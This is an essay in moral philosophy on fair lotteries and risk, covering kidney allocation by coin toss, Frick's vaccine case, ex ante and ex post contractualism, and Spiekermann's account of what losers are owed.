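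This is a good reason to doubt State Dominance when people have different attitudes to risk. It is less helpful for Ann and Bob, who may have the same attitude. Stefánsson says that once we allow some exceptions, it is hard to see why unequal chances shouldn't be another. But the exception for the two women depends on respecting a preference they share, and Ann and Bob don't share one, since Ann would do better without the toss.

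### What a draw may cost

If what could have happened has value, it should sometimes justify accepting a smaller expected benefit. Suppose that Ann would live for another 20 years with the kidney and Bob for another 19. If the planner values saving Ann at 100, saving Bob is worth 95. Adding 4 for the fair chance makes the toss worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 95 + 4, or 101.5, so the planner should prefer it to saving Ann. Many people would agree that one extra year shouldn't deprive Bob of his chance. The philosopher Frances Kamm uses the term "irrelevant utilities" for gains too small to decide between people with so much at stake.

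It is harder to accept that the hospital should lose lives for the sake of a coin toss. If arranging the toss takes so long that the kidney has a 3 per cent chance of spoiling, the toss is worth 0.97 × 104, or about 101, and the planner should still prefer it. If a thousand hospitals did the same, about thirty more patients would die. A smaller bonus would reduce the number of deaths but not eliminate them. Stefánsson leaves open the possibility that making sure somebody is saved might take priority over improving anyone's chances. The doctor could then toss the coin only when this didn't endanger the kidney.

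If chances have diminishing value, it can be right to save about half as many lives on average, as the mine example shows. The owners can rescue the trapped miner, who would then have the same 98% chance of avoiding a fatal accident as everybody else, or they can raise the chances of 100 other miners from 98% to 98.98%. Either choice saves about one life on average, and Stefánsson would rescue the trapped man. If a chance *p* is worth √*p*, the owners should still rescue him when the safety measures would protect 200 miners and save almost two lives on average. Stefánsson sees it as a merit of his view that it supports the rescue in such cases without putting the trapped man ahead of any number of others. On his view, the owners should not rescue him if they could instead raise the chances of ten million miners by ten percentage points each.

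Stefánsson also faces a case in which diminishing value seems to favour the wrong people. We can either rescue one person from certain death or give each of a million doomed people a one-in-a-million chance of living. On average, one person survives either way. But if the million chances are independent, there is about a 37 per cent probability that none of them survives. Stefánsson accepts that his view favours giving the million people their chances.

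If each extra bit of chance up to one half is worth less than the bit before, a million people's one-in-a-million chances are worth more than two people's half chances, because the total probability is the same and the first bits are worth the most. So anyone who defends the coin toss by saying that two half chances are worth more than saving Ann for certain must accept that the million tiny chances are worth more too. He allows that the value of extra chances may start to rise again when a person is close to certain survival, but this would not raise the value of saving Ann enough to avoid the result.

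### Eyal's case against fair chances

In *Against Fair Chances*, the bioethicist Nir Eyal argues that fairness applies to how people fare, not directly to their prospects or risks, so equal chances are not good in themselves. He connects two disputes that are usually treated separately. In one, a health service could save more lives by spending its whole HIV budget on prevention, but patients who are already infected would then have no hope of treatment. In the other, a gap between rich and poor seems worse when a racial minority makes up a large share of the poor. Eyal thinks both disputes depend on whether fairness protects people because they are at high risk, and he denies that it does.

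Eyal's best-known example, which Stefánsson quotes at length, takes place in a British city during the Blitz. Someone at a power station sees that a streetlamp is still lit and that German pilots are likely to aim at the house beside it. Switching off the lamp would be expensive but would probably save the people inside. But the city is so crowded that the bombs will then hit another house. Eyal doubts there is a strong reason to pay a lot of money merely to move the danger. He used the case against equalising epistemic probabilities, but Stefánsson accepts that it is also a problem for his own view. If the bombs' new target is truly random, switching off the lamp gives everyone the same objective chance of being hit, and Stefánsson's view implies that this is worth some money.

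Stefánsson suggests that we may be reluctant to switch off the lamp because we would then play a part in killing whoever died instead. He also suggests that we may be misled by how quickly the danger moves to someone else, even though a risk is just as bad a moment later. He doesn't expect these replies to satisfy everyone, and says he will presumably have to accept a counterintuitive result. The first reply is more promising, but it wouldn't apply if the lamp went out by default and the city could save money by keeping it on. By letting the lamp go out, the city would still be paying to change who died, without reducing the number of deaths.

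A choice between two vaccines raises the same problem. One would kill a particular child with a rare mutation, and the other would kill one child at random. Stefánsson would pay something to use the second, and most people would probably find it easier to live with. He would still pay more for it than for the first even if an oracle had already told us which child it would kill. He uses "chance" to mean roughly the probability that the best overall theory of the world gives to events of that kind. A child's chance of dying can therefore be low even if someone can foresee the death, which is impossible with objective chances in the strict sense. He again admits that the result may seem counterintuitive. It is hard to see what the extra money would buy, since we would know which child would die with either vaccine.

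Eyal's view also faces an objection. Two countries could have the same number of equally poor people, with poverty striking at random in one and falling almost entirely on a single minority in the other. If only personal outcomes matter to fairness, the second country's distribution is no less fair in itself. Eyal could still condemn any discrimination that produced it, or the stigma and political weakness that follow from it. But many people would say that children born into the minority never had a fair chance, and that this is unfair in itself.

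The kidney toss has almost no downside, so it is a poor test of how much a fair chance is worth. A doctor who agrees with Eyal can still toss the coin to reassure the patients or to guard against her own prejudice. She would disagree with Stefánsson only if she had no prejudice and the patients never found out, or if the toss had a downside, as switching off the streetlamp does.

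## What complaint remains after a gamble goes badly

A man bets his savings on a horse and loses. He may regret it, but most people would say he can't complain of injustice, because he could have kept his money. Bob didn't have that choice. If the doctor reminds him that he had a fair chance, he can reply that he never agreed to stake his life on a coin toss. The fifty people killed by the town's vaccine could say much the same. If good prospects beforehand answer their complaints, it can't be because they chose to gamble.

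### Gambles people choose

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the gambler's loss bad option luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* defines option luck as how a gamble turns out when someone accepts a risk that they should have anticipated and might have declined. Other luck is brute luck, such as going blind from a genetic condition. Many egalitarians think it unjust for people to be worse off than others through bad brute luck. Dworkin didn't think inequalities from option luck were unjust. In his view, people should bear the consequences of the lives they choose, and those who choose a safe life give up the gains that tempt others to gamble. If the state taxed the winners to repay the losers, nobody could really gamble.

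Not every risk that people choose is optional in this sense. Suppose a farmer can plant in a field with a 75% chance of losing the crop to cold or in one with a 70% chance of losing it to flooding. If he chooses the first field and the cold destroys his crop, he has taken that risk deliberately, but he would probably have lost the crop in the other field too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore counts his loss as mostly brute luck. So part of the answer to the man at the races is that he had a safe alternative. Bob wouldn't have had one even if he had signed a form agreeing to the toss.

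Some egalitarians think that even people who choose to gamble can suffer an injustice when they lose. The economist Marc Fleurbaey argues that justice requires us to help a motorcyclist who knowingly rides without a helmet and is badly hurt, while Dworkin's supporters would call this help charity. All-luck egalitarians go further and treat any inequality that comes from luck as unjust. They point out that someone who chooses to bet still doesn't choose the outcome.

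Carl Knight develops this view in *Egalitarian Justice and Expected Value*. He contrasts someone who loses a house through an unlucky investment with someone who deliberately sets fire to one. Both made a choice, but luck played a much larger part in the investor's loss. Knight proposes that people should end up with the expected value of their choices. If each house is worth $300,000, an investor who took a 1% chance of losing his should end up with $297,000, ignoring any profit he might have made. An owner who started a fire with a 99% chance of destroying his house should end up with $3,000.

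Knight would base these sums on the probabilities that people's evidence warranted, and he would have the whole community pay, not only the gamblers who won. Bad weather can ruin every farmer in a region at once, leaving no winning farmers to compensate them. He accepts that egalitarians of his kind would have reason to ban gambling or undo its effects, which would disappoint people who enjoy it.

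But an unjust result needn't give the loser a complaint. The philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished justice from legitimacy, and called something legitimate when nobody has a just grievance against it. An all-luck egalitarian could use this distinction to say it is unjust for the man at the races to be poorer than the winners, even though he has no grievance against anyone.

The philosopher Peter Vallentyne thinks that equal prospects can sometimes justify a bad outcome to someone who never chose to gamble. If two people have equally good opportunities at the start of life and face the same risk of malaria, he thinks justice doesn't require anyone to compensate the one who catches it. Vallentyne acknowledges that this view has difficulty with a caste society that assigns babies to castes by a fair lottery. Everyone starts with the same prospects, but the society still seems unjust. Someone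 in the lowest caste could accept that the draw was fair but still object that there was no need for a lowest caste. Bob can't make the same objection, because the doctor couldn't have saved both patients.

### Whether Bob should have agreed

In Henning's example, two people have equal claims to use a car for the afternoon, and they agree to toss a coin for it. The loser no longer has an equal claim, and if he protests, he goes back on the agreement. Without an agreement, neither of them would be entitled to shout "heads", toss a coin and drive off. So if Ann and Bob had agreed to a toss, the agreement might have removed the loser's claim, and nobody would need to show that a chance had satisfied it. If Bob didn't agree, perhaps it is enough that he had good reason to.

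Rescuers often can't ask for consent, and Henning suspects that two castaways would each just insist on being saved. Defenders of lotteries therefore have to argue that the castaways ought to consent. The philosopher David Estlund has argued that political authority can rest on a duty to consent, even if people haven't consented. But Henning thinks that if the castaways have a duty to accept a lottery, the likeliest reasons are that lotteries are fair and that the castaways' claims are equal. These would be reasons to hold a lottery whether or not anyone consented. If they fail to show that the rescuer must hold one, they can't show that the castaways must agree to one.

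Perhaps it would simply be prudent for the castaways to agree to a coin toss. People arguing over a car may have no better way to settle the matter, but a rescuer with a lifeboat can just steer towards one of the castaways. Each castaway would have a reason to agree to a toss if they feared the rescuer was likely to favour the other. If two people in the same position then bargained over the odds, they would settle on 50-50.

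Henning replies that castaways don't generally have reason to think the odds are against them. Two castaways also can't both be right to think so if the rescuer is sure to save one of them, since their chances then add up to 100%. He also objects that defenders of lotteries think it wrong to save someone without holding one, so the castaways would be agreeing to a lottery out of fear that the rescuer would otherwise wrong them. He compares this to letting someone beat you up because you are afraid he will do something worse.

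The comparison works against people who think lotteries are obligatory, but Henning doubts that they are. If a rescuer may simply pick someone, the castaways need not fear being wronged. Their agreement to a toss could then be valid, but the rescuer wouldn't need it.

It is also hard to argue that both patients should accept a toss for the kidney, since each would do better by being given it outright. The argument for accepting is stronger when a single policy gives everyone better prospects than any alternative.

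### A vaccine for a million children

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) examines in detail a case of this kind devised by the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill one million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all, but the virus would permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. A second vaccine would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of getting no protection and dying. The children's risks are independent, so about 1,000 would die. The probability that none would die is 0.999^1,000,000, or less than 1 in 10^434.

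Rüger suggests rating a child's wellbeing at 10 for a life in full health, 8 for a life with a paralysed leg and 0 for death.

| | Paralysing vaccine | Risky vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Each child's expected wellbeing | 8 | 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 |
| Wellbeing of the worst-off child afterwards | 8 | 0 |
| Expected deaths | 0 | 1,000 |

Frick approaches the choice as a contractualist. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an action is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, describes two rules for deciding what people can reasonably reject. People can object only for reasons that concern an individual, not a group. They also can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

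Contractualists therefore look for the strongest complaint any one person has against each policy, and choose the policy whose strongest complaint is weakest. In one of Scanlon's examples, a worker in a television transmitter room is getting painful electric shocks, and the only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as the worker's. Contractualists don't add the viewers' complaints together, so they would save him. The viewers have complaints only in the sense that they have some reason to object, and the worker's stronger reason overrides theirs.

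Contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint when nobody knows who will be harmed. Ex ante contractualists, including Frick and the philosopher Aaron James, multiply the complaint against a harm by the probability of suffering it. Scanlon took this side in 2013, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article. On Rüger's figures, a child who dies loses 8, because the other vaccine would have left them alive with a paralysed leg. A 0.1% chance of this loss amounts to 0.008. With the paralysing vaccine, each child would lose a 99.9% chance of being 2 better off, which amounts to almost 2. Ex ante contractualists therefore choose the risky vaccine.

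Ex post contractualists, including Sophia Reibetanz, Rüger and, in 1998, Scanlon, look at how the children will actually fare. They must choose a vaccine before they know the outcome, but they can foresee that some children will die. Reibetanz argued that if we know a policy will harm someone, we should give that person's complaint its full weight, even if we can't yet tell who it will be. A child who dies loses 8 and a child with a paralysed leg loses at most 2, so ex post contractualists choose the paralysing vaccine.

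Frick's main argument for the risky vaccine begins with a doctor who has only one child to treat and cares only about her. He would give her the risky vaccine, because 9.99 is more than 8. He would do the same even if paralysis were much less bad than Rüger supposes, as long as it was more than about a thousandth as bad as death. Adding more children with the same prospects, up to a million, doesn't change what is best for any of them, so it is hard to see why the doctor should then choose something worse for every child.

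If the doctor chooses the risky vaccine, he can tell the parents of a child who died that he did what was best for their child, given what anyone knew. If he chooses the other vaccine, he can't say this to any of the million children with a paralysed leg. Rüger calls this argument "very seductive" but rejects it. The argument gives the bereaved parents a better answer than Bob gets, because the doctor could never tell Bob that a coin toss was the best he could do for him.

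The parents could reply that the doctor knew that about 1,000 children would die and could have saved them all. Frick would answer that knowing some children will die is different from knowing of any particular child that they will die. As far as anyone could tell, no child had more than a 0.1% chance of dying. He would judge differently if the vaccine were certain to fail 1,000 identified children because of their genes. But the parents now know which child died, and they may not see why they should describe the loss as it looked before anyone knew.

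### Falling debris

The main objection to ex post contractualism is that it seems to forbid too much. Endörfer discusses a case in which pieces occasionally fall off aeroplanes and injure people on the ground. Ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury. One of them is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses his left arm.

About ten people will be injured like this, and the chance that nobody will be is less than 1 in 20,000. Losing an arm is much worse than giving up flying, so it seems ex post contractualists must ban air travel. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford has pointed out that many ordinary activities carry a remote risk of severe harm to others. Ex ante contractualists can permit flying, because a one-in-a-million risk of losing an arm is a smaller burden than never being able to fly.

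Endörfer argues that compensation can rescue the ex post view. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury. If everyone hurt by debris received this amount, nobody would have a stronger complaint than the people who would otherwise have to give up flying. The expected cost would be about $5 million, which a large number of passengers could easily share.

Endörfer then uses compensation to argue against the ex ante view. The airlines could instead pay fifty cents to everyone under a flight path and give nothing more to those who were injured. This would also cost $5 million, and each person's expected payment would be the same, since a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 is worth fifty cents. If the airlines raised the payment to a dollar, people who cared only about expected value would prefer it to the promise of compensation. It seems that ex ante contractualists would then have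 to tell Jeb that he had already received his dollar, which Endörfer finds callous.

Ex ante contractualists could reply that we have a general duty to help injured people. Endörfer argues that if this duty is as generous as full compensation, ex post contractualists can rely on it too, so they no longer have to ban flying. If it covers only something like emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. Ex ante contractualists could also say that people are cautious and would rather be insured. Endörfer answers that most people would give up insurance against such a small risk if the payment in advance were large enough.

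This is a good objection to any view on which Jeb's prospects settle everything that others owe him. It doesn't show that allowing the flights wronged him, because flying could be permissible even if the passengers should pay for his arm. Compensation also works much better for Jeb than for the children. No payment could compensate a child for dying, so compensation can't help ex post contractualists accept the risky vaccine.

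### Hostages and miners

Rüger objects to the ex ante view with a case about a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass and the other 25 of extra-heavy glass. A bystander must tell him where to shoot, or he will kill everyone. If he shoots at the ordinary box, the person inside will die and the others will be unharmed. If he shoots at the other boxes, the glass will stop the bullets but crack and permanently disfigure the 25 people inside, leaving each with a wellbeing of 9.5 instead of 10.

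If the bystander can see a hostage named Zeta in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that she should save Zeta, because none of the others would lose nearly as much. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage's expected wellbeing is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. So ex ante contractualists must let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger can't see why opaque boxes should make this difference. The same problem would arise if nobody were in the ordinary box yet and the villain drew lots for the boxes after the bystander chose, since the odds would be the same.

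The number of hostages also affects the answer. If there were 20 heavy boxes instead of 25, the two options would be equally good for each hostage. If there were fewer than 20, the bystander should protect the person in the ordinary box. Adding hostages doesn't make anyone's injury worse, so Rüger thinks the ex ante view allows the kind of aggregation that contractualists wanted to avoid. Frick calls it "counting the numbers without aggregating", because extra hostages matter only by making each person less likely to be the one who dies.

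Frick's description seems fair, and all the hostages would want the bystander to choose the ordinary box if they cared only about their own expected wellbeing. The case is also more like the vaccine case than it first appears. Anyone who chooses the risky vaccine accepts about 1,000 deaths to spare the other 999,000 children a paralysed leg, so someone who can't accept the hostage's death has some reason to reconsider the vaccine. But the difference between 10 and 9.5 may be hard to take seriously when a life is at stake, and many people will feel more confident about sparing a million children a paralysed leg.

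Ex ante contractualists can also give numbers too little weight. In Frick's version of the mine case, the owners can spend money either on rescuing a trapped miner or on safety measures that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 others. The safety measures would save about two lives, but the trapped man's complaint is fifty times as strong as anyone else's, so ex ante contractualists would rescue him. If the measures protected 1,000 miners, they would save about twenty lives, but no miner's complaint would be any stronger. Frick admits that his view "goes too far" in that case, and he would let other moral principles, such as concern for the total loss of life, overrule it.

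Rüger thinks this makes the theory ad hoc, and he points out that ex post contractualists could do the same by saying that the dead children would have the strongest complaint, but that paralysing a leg in each of a million children is too much harm to accept for saving 1,000. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, also concludes that ex ante contractualism may be unable to provide a complete ethics of risk, although it captures common intuitions in many cases.

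Both kinds of contractualist could choose the risky vaccine, but they would say different things to the bereaved parents. Ex ante contractualists would say that the choice was justifiable to the child. Ex post contractualists who let the total overrule their theory would have to admit that the child had the strongest complaint, and that they went ahead because of what was at stake for everyone else.

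### When it is possible that nobody will be harmed

Ex post contractualists also need to say how much a victim's complaint counts when harm is foreseeable but not certain. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, shows why it would be arbitrary to give the complaint full weight only when somebody is sure to be harmed. Suppose a coin toss will harm one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. Somebody is certain to be harmed, so the loser's complaint counts in full. But the coin could conceivably land on its edge and harm nobody, and it would be strange if that tiny possibility made a large difference to the complaint.

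A better approach is to discount the complaint by the probability that someone will have it. Steuwer ranks the people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, regardless of who they are. Suppose each of forty million Californians faces an independent one-in-forty-million risk of being shot dead by an automatic gun. The chance that at least one person will die is about 63%, compared with 26% for at least two and 8% for at least three. So the complaint of whoever fares worst is 63% as strong as a complaint against certain death, although each Californian's own risk is tiny.

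Rüger uses a similar idea to defend the ex post view in the mine case. The safety measures would save two of the 100 miners on average, but the chance that at least two would otherwise die is only about 60%. An ex post contractualist can take this into account rather than treating the choice as one between saving one person and saving two for certain.

But discounting has an odd result when everyone faces a common risk. Steuwer replaces the guns with a gas that has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing every Californian. The expected number of deaths is still one, but whoever fares worst now has only a one-in-forty-million chance of dying. So ex post contractualists who discount complaints would object to the guns much more than to the gas.

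The town's vaccine and its dam also differ in this way, although the expected number of deaths is the same. With the vaccine, somebody is almost certain to die, so the strongest ex post complaint has nearly full weight. With the dam, it has only a thousandth of that weight, because the dam will probably hold. When everyone shares a risk like this, looking at whoever fares worst gives the same result as looking at each person's own prospects. It would be hard to explain to people threatened by the dam that their deaths count for less beforehand because they would all die together.

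Contractualists could avoid this by adding up the small complaints about the gas. But Steuwer argues that they would then have no reason not to add up the football viewers' annoyance too. They could try to add up only complaints about serious harms, such as death. But ex ante contractualists could do the same, which would let them answer some of the cases that make the ex post view attractive.

The philosopher Victor Tadros thinks there is a special reason to avoid making it certain that someone will be harmed. He would rather accept a 75% chance that someone will die, including a 25% chance that two people will, than a certainty that one person will, even though the expected number of deaths is one either way. Steuwer replies that a death is just as bad for the person who dies, however many others die with them. This seems right, so ex post contractualists can't easily justify giving the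 first death so much more weight than the rest.

### Gaining at someone else's expense

The examples so far suggest that it matters how people's risks are connected. Rowe (2019), in *Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off*, argues that a particular complaint arises when one person can gain only if another loses. He imagines two children who are about to go blind, and values full sight at 1, partial sight at 0.8 and blindness at 0.65. One treatment is certain to give a child partial sight. The other is equally likely to cure a child completely or leave them blind, so its expected value is 0.825.

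If there were only one child, Rowe would choose the riskier treatment, because it is better for that child on average. He would also give it to both children if their results were independent. There would be a 50% chance that one of them ended up blind and the other fully cured, but the cure wouldn't have come at the blind child's expense, because neither result would affect the other and both children could have been cured.

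Now suppose the riskier treatment is certain to cure one child and leave the other blind, and each child is equally likely to be the one cured. Each child's prospects are the same as before, but whoever goes blind can say that the other child is better off at their expense. Rowe thinks this can be a reason to give both children the safer treatment, even though it is slightly worse for each on average.

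If he is right, Frick can argue from one child to a million only because the children's risks are separate. No child survives the virus because another child died, so the bereaved parents don't have this complaint. Bob does seem to have it, because Ann could live only if he died. So a fair lottery seems to leave a complaint that a risky vaccine doesn't. The doctor could have avoided that complaint only by wasting the kidney, because no treatment would have left both Ann and Bob moderately well. In Rowe's example, by contrast, the safer treatment is a real alternative.

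It is unclear why Rowe's distinction between linked and independent treatments should matter to the child left blind. That child's odds were the same in both versions, and the results are the same too if the independent treatments happen to cure only one child. The distinction is easier to defend as a point about the person choosing. In the linked version, the doctor knows that she will leave one child blind while curing the other, whereas with independent treatments she can hope to cure both.

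Jeb's case shows another way people can gain at someone's expense. The passengers would reach their destinations even if nothing fell on him, but they get all the benefits of flying while he gets only the risk. Jeb could complain about that even if nothing ever hit him. The vaccinated children couldn't make this complaint, because each stood to gain from the vaccine.

The answers to Bob and to the bereaved parents also depend on the doctor and the health authority not having created the danger. The doctor didn't cause the shortage of kidneys, and the children would all have died without a vaccine. Suppose the health authority had carelessly released the virus. It could still truthfully tell the parents that the risky vaccine was the best option for their child, and it may have been right to use it. But this would defend only its choice of vaccine, and the parents could object that their child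 should never have needed one. In his thesis, Rowe asks why imposing a risk needs justifying at all, apart from any harm that results, and gives the example of playing Russian roulette on strangers. Someone who did this could give every stranger the same chance of being shot, but that wouldn't answer the victim's complaint, because the shooter didn't have to endanger anyone.

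## Whether it matters that the loser was fixed in advance

In the vaccine case, the doctor can tell the bereaved parents that, as far as anyone knew, their child had only a 0.1% chance of dying. But suppose a gene had made the vaccine useless to that child from the start. The parents could then reply that their child never had a 99.9% chance of living, and that the doctor only thought so because he didn't know about the gene.

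The loser of a lottery for a kidney can also be fixed in advance. Kornhauser and Sager describe, without recommending it, a rule that gives a scarce good to whoever has the larger pancreas. Until somebody scans Ann and Bob, each has an epistemic probability of one half of winning, and the doctor can't use the rule to favour either of them. But if Bob's pancreas is smaller, his objective chance is already zero. Broome thinks a loser has a complaint if winning was "never on the cards". As Steuwer explains the point, every loser has some grounds for complaint, and a loser who could never have won has more.

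### Four ways to pick a winner

Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, develops this complaint into a theory of which lotteries to use. He compares several procedures that give two claimants (his Y and Z, here Ann and Bob) equal epistemic probabilities of winning. In each case, the person choosing is known to be impartial, the claimants haven't agreed to anything, and the same rule has been in place for a long time. Any difference between the procedures must therefore come from how they pick the winner.

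The doctor could toss a coin. If Bob loses, the slightest change in how the coin spun would have saved him.

She could use dates of conception instead. Suppose she knows that exactly one of the patients was conceived on an even day of the month, and a test will show which. She gives the kidney to that patient, who isn't Bob. For Bob to have won, his parents would have had to conceive on a different day. A different sperm would almost certainly have reached the egg, and the child would have been somebody else. So Bob could not have won, although another person might have been born in his place and won.

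In a variant, the doctor tests only Bob. If Bob was conceived on an even day, he gets the kidney, and otherwise Ann does. The odds are the same as before. But if Ann loses, she can truly say that she might have won, because only Bob's date of conception would have had to be different. If Bob loses, he can't say this, and Spiekermann thinks he has a stronger complaint than Ann would have had.

Dutch universities used to allocate some places on oversubscribed courses by lottery. For the last procedure, suppose that Ann and Bob each drew a number in such a lottery 25 years ago, and the doctor now gives the kidney to whoever drew the lower one. Bob's number was among the highest in the country. If it had been lower, he would have studied in a different city, made different friends and had different partners. He would still have been Bob, but perhaps very different from how he is now.

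Spiekermann concludes that a doctor can truthfully tell either possible loser "you could easily have won" only if the lottery meets four conditions:

- Identity Preservation: the loser could have won and still been the same person, and this was reasonably likely.
- Easy Reversal: the same lottery, correctly run, could have had the opposite result without much else being different.
- Psychological Similarity: if the loser had won in that way, they would have been much like the person they are now.
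- Symmetry: the design of the lottery doesn't make the loser and the imagined winner more alike for one claimant than for the other.

| Procedure | Identity Preservation | Easy Reversal | Psychological Similarity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Both conception dates | Not met | Met | Not met | Met |
| Bob's conception date only | Met for Ann, not for Bob | Met | Met for Ann, not for Bob | Not met |
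| Old university number | Met | Met | Not met | Met |

*How the four procedures fare. Spiekermann assumes that all of them meet Easy Reversal, leaving aside the question of identity.*

Spiekermann thinks only the variant that tests Bob alone is unfair. The university numbers and the rule that uses both conception dates treat the patients alike, but they are worse than a coin toss because they leave the doctor with less to say to the loser. Here Spiekermann disagrees with Elster and with Kornhauser and Sager, who think one random event is enough, however early in the process it happens.

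Bob could also have won by conception date if the doctor had favoured odd days instead of even ones. Spiekermann doesn't count this because it would have been a different lottery, and nobody can defend a procedure by pointing out that another one would have had a different result. He also doesn't let Bob imagine drawing a lower university number and then living the same life. He uses a test from the philosopher David Lewis, who thought we should avoid imagining small miracles when we ask what would have happened. It would take something like a miracle for Bob's character to turn out the same in a different city with different friends.

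The four conditions don't quite match Broome's complaint, because they exclude lotteries that tie a loser's defeat to who he is, but not every lottery whose result is already settled. Suppose that 25 years ago a clerk tossed a coin for Ann and Bob and sealed the result in an envelope, which the doctor opens today. If the coin had landed the other way, Bob would have lived the same life up to now, so the old toss seems to meet every condition. Yet when the doctor decides to use it, the result is as settled as the size of Bob's pancreas. Even the pancreas rule may meet the conditions, since Bob's pancreas could presumably have grown a little larger without making him a different person. In a footnote, Spiekermann mentions an alternative theory that requires fair objective chances and a random event just before the doctor acts on it. That theory would exclude both the envelope and the pancreas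 rule.

### Respect and disappointed hopes

Spiekermann thinks a lottery should reconcile losers to the result as far as possible, and he gives two reasons why telling them "you could easily have won" helps. One is that it shows them respect. He imagines a Republican telling his former partner, a Democratic activist, that they would have made a great couple without her politics. This is disrespectful because she wouldn't be the person she is without her activism. Similarly, a doctor who uses the old university numbers can tell Bob only that he could easily have won if he had been somebody different.

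The comparison is a little unfair to the doctor. The former partner dislikes something about the activist and wishes it were gone, whereas the doctor has nothing against people with high lottery numbers. Bob may find the doctor's explanation unhelpful, but it is less clear why it should insult him.

The other reason is what Spiekermann calls retroactive disillusion, the disappointment of finding out that one's hopes were never realistic. A patient who hopes to win by his university number learns afterwards that he had already lost. With a coin, his hope was justified until the toss. But the doctor can prevent this disillusion by telling the patients that the result already exists and nobody has looked at it. People waiting for a biopsy result know that it won't change, but can still hope for good news without believing anything false.

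Someone might object that equal epistemic probabilities show the doctor's impartiality, and that she owes the loser nothing more. Spiekermann replies that she still has to explain why she used one lottery when she could have used another. He also thinks fairness isn't the only thing that matters in a lottery, so a perfectly fair one can still give losers a poor reason to accept it. This seems right when the doctor has a coin in her pocket but looks up conception dates instead. His point matters less if the dates are all she has.

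### The doomed children

In Frick's vaccine case, a random process after the injection determines which of the million children get no protection. Spiekermann compares this with a version in which 1,000 of the children have genes that guarantee the vaccine will harm them, and there is no time to identify them. So that the victims survive, he supposes that the vaccine leaves them with a lifelong disability and severe pain. He suspects that ex ante contractualists prefer examples in which the losers die because "dead losers do not ask for reasons".

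If the process was random, the doctor can tell a child who was harmed that the outcome could easily have been different, and that he would have said the same to any other child who was harmed. He can't truthfully say this to a child whose genes made the harm certain. Spiekermann argues that this child would have needed different genes to escape, and a child with different genes would have been somebody else.

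This argument rests on the assumption that nobody could have had different genes. It is plausible that nobody could have come from a different sperm, but less plausible that nobody could have differed in a single gene. If a copying error soon after conception caused the harmful mutation, it seems the same child could have been born without it. In that case, even a child who was certain to be harmed at the time of the injection could have escaped harm at some earlier point.

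Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, denies that the two versions differ in any way that matters to the children. He asks us to compare two lottery tickets with the same prize and the same odds. For the first, a truly random device will draw the winner after the tickets are sold. The second is a scratch card, so it is already a winner or a loser. If you held the first ticket and somebody offered to swap it for the scratch card plus a little cash, you would have no good reason to refuse. He also thinks it is no worse to lose by a settled process than by an unsettled one. In his words, the value of a chance is "strictly parasitic upon the value of the good itself".

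Spiekermann answers that people often care about how a result comes about as well as what it is, and that this needn't be irrational. He also thinks the scratch card is a bad comparison, because somebody who buys a losing card could easily have bought a different one, while the doomed children couldn't have picked different genes.

It is hard to see why someone who only wants the prize would refuse Frick's trade, or why Bob should prefer a coin toss to a name that somebody had already written down. Suppose the random vaccine harmed 0.11% of children and the vaccine whose victims were fixed in advance harmed 0.1%. A health authority that chose the random one so that it could tell the victims they might have escaped would harm about 100 more children per million. Few parents would want it to do that. Spiekermann could agree, because he claims only that we have some reason to prefer the random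 process.

In his answer about scratch cards, Spiekermann concedes that a loser could easily have won, even though the printer settles which cards will win before anyone buys them. So his objection must be that the children had no way of ending up with a different ticket, not simply that the result was already settled.

### Luckless victims and doomed ones

Steuwer credits Spiekermann with the idea that a loser might easily have won, but gives it much more weight than Spiekermann does. He calls the victims of a random process luckless, to distinguish them from victims who are doomed. Spiekermann says that doomed children get a weaker reason for what happened to them. Steuwer thinks each of them has a complaint against harm that is certain, and that the doctor shouldn't discount it just because he can't name the child. "The child with the gene" already refers to a particular child, while "whichever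 child turns out to be unlucky" doesn't yet refer to anybody.

One of Steuwer's arguments concerns Frick's step from one child to a million. He imagines that each child has a guardian who knows everything about that child. If the vaccine fails at random, every guardian would still accept it, because even full information wouldn't show which children it will fail. If a gene dooms some children, their guardians would refuse. Parents who agree to the vaccine without knowing about the gene agree only because they lack information, and he thinks hypothetical consent of that sort counts for nothing.

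Steuwer also describes two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases. A doctor has to give them the same treatment and doesn't know who has which disease. If she thinks of them by name, they have the same prospects and their interests seem to coincide. But she knows that whatever she does will help one of them at the other's expense. Steuwer thinks she would be deceiving herself if she treated the choice as free of conflict.

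Steuwer's most striking example comes from Anatol Rapoport, who couldn't vouch for its truth. At an Allied air base in the South Pacific during the Second World War, pilots had only a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. An alternative plan would have sent half of them out with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and spared the rest. Out of every 100 pilots, 50 would die instead of 75. The base rejected the plan, and Steuwer thinks the best explanation is that it would have sent particular men to certain death.

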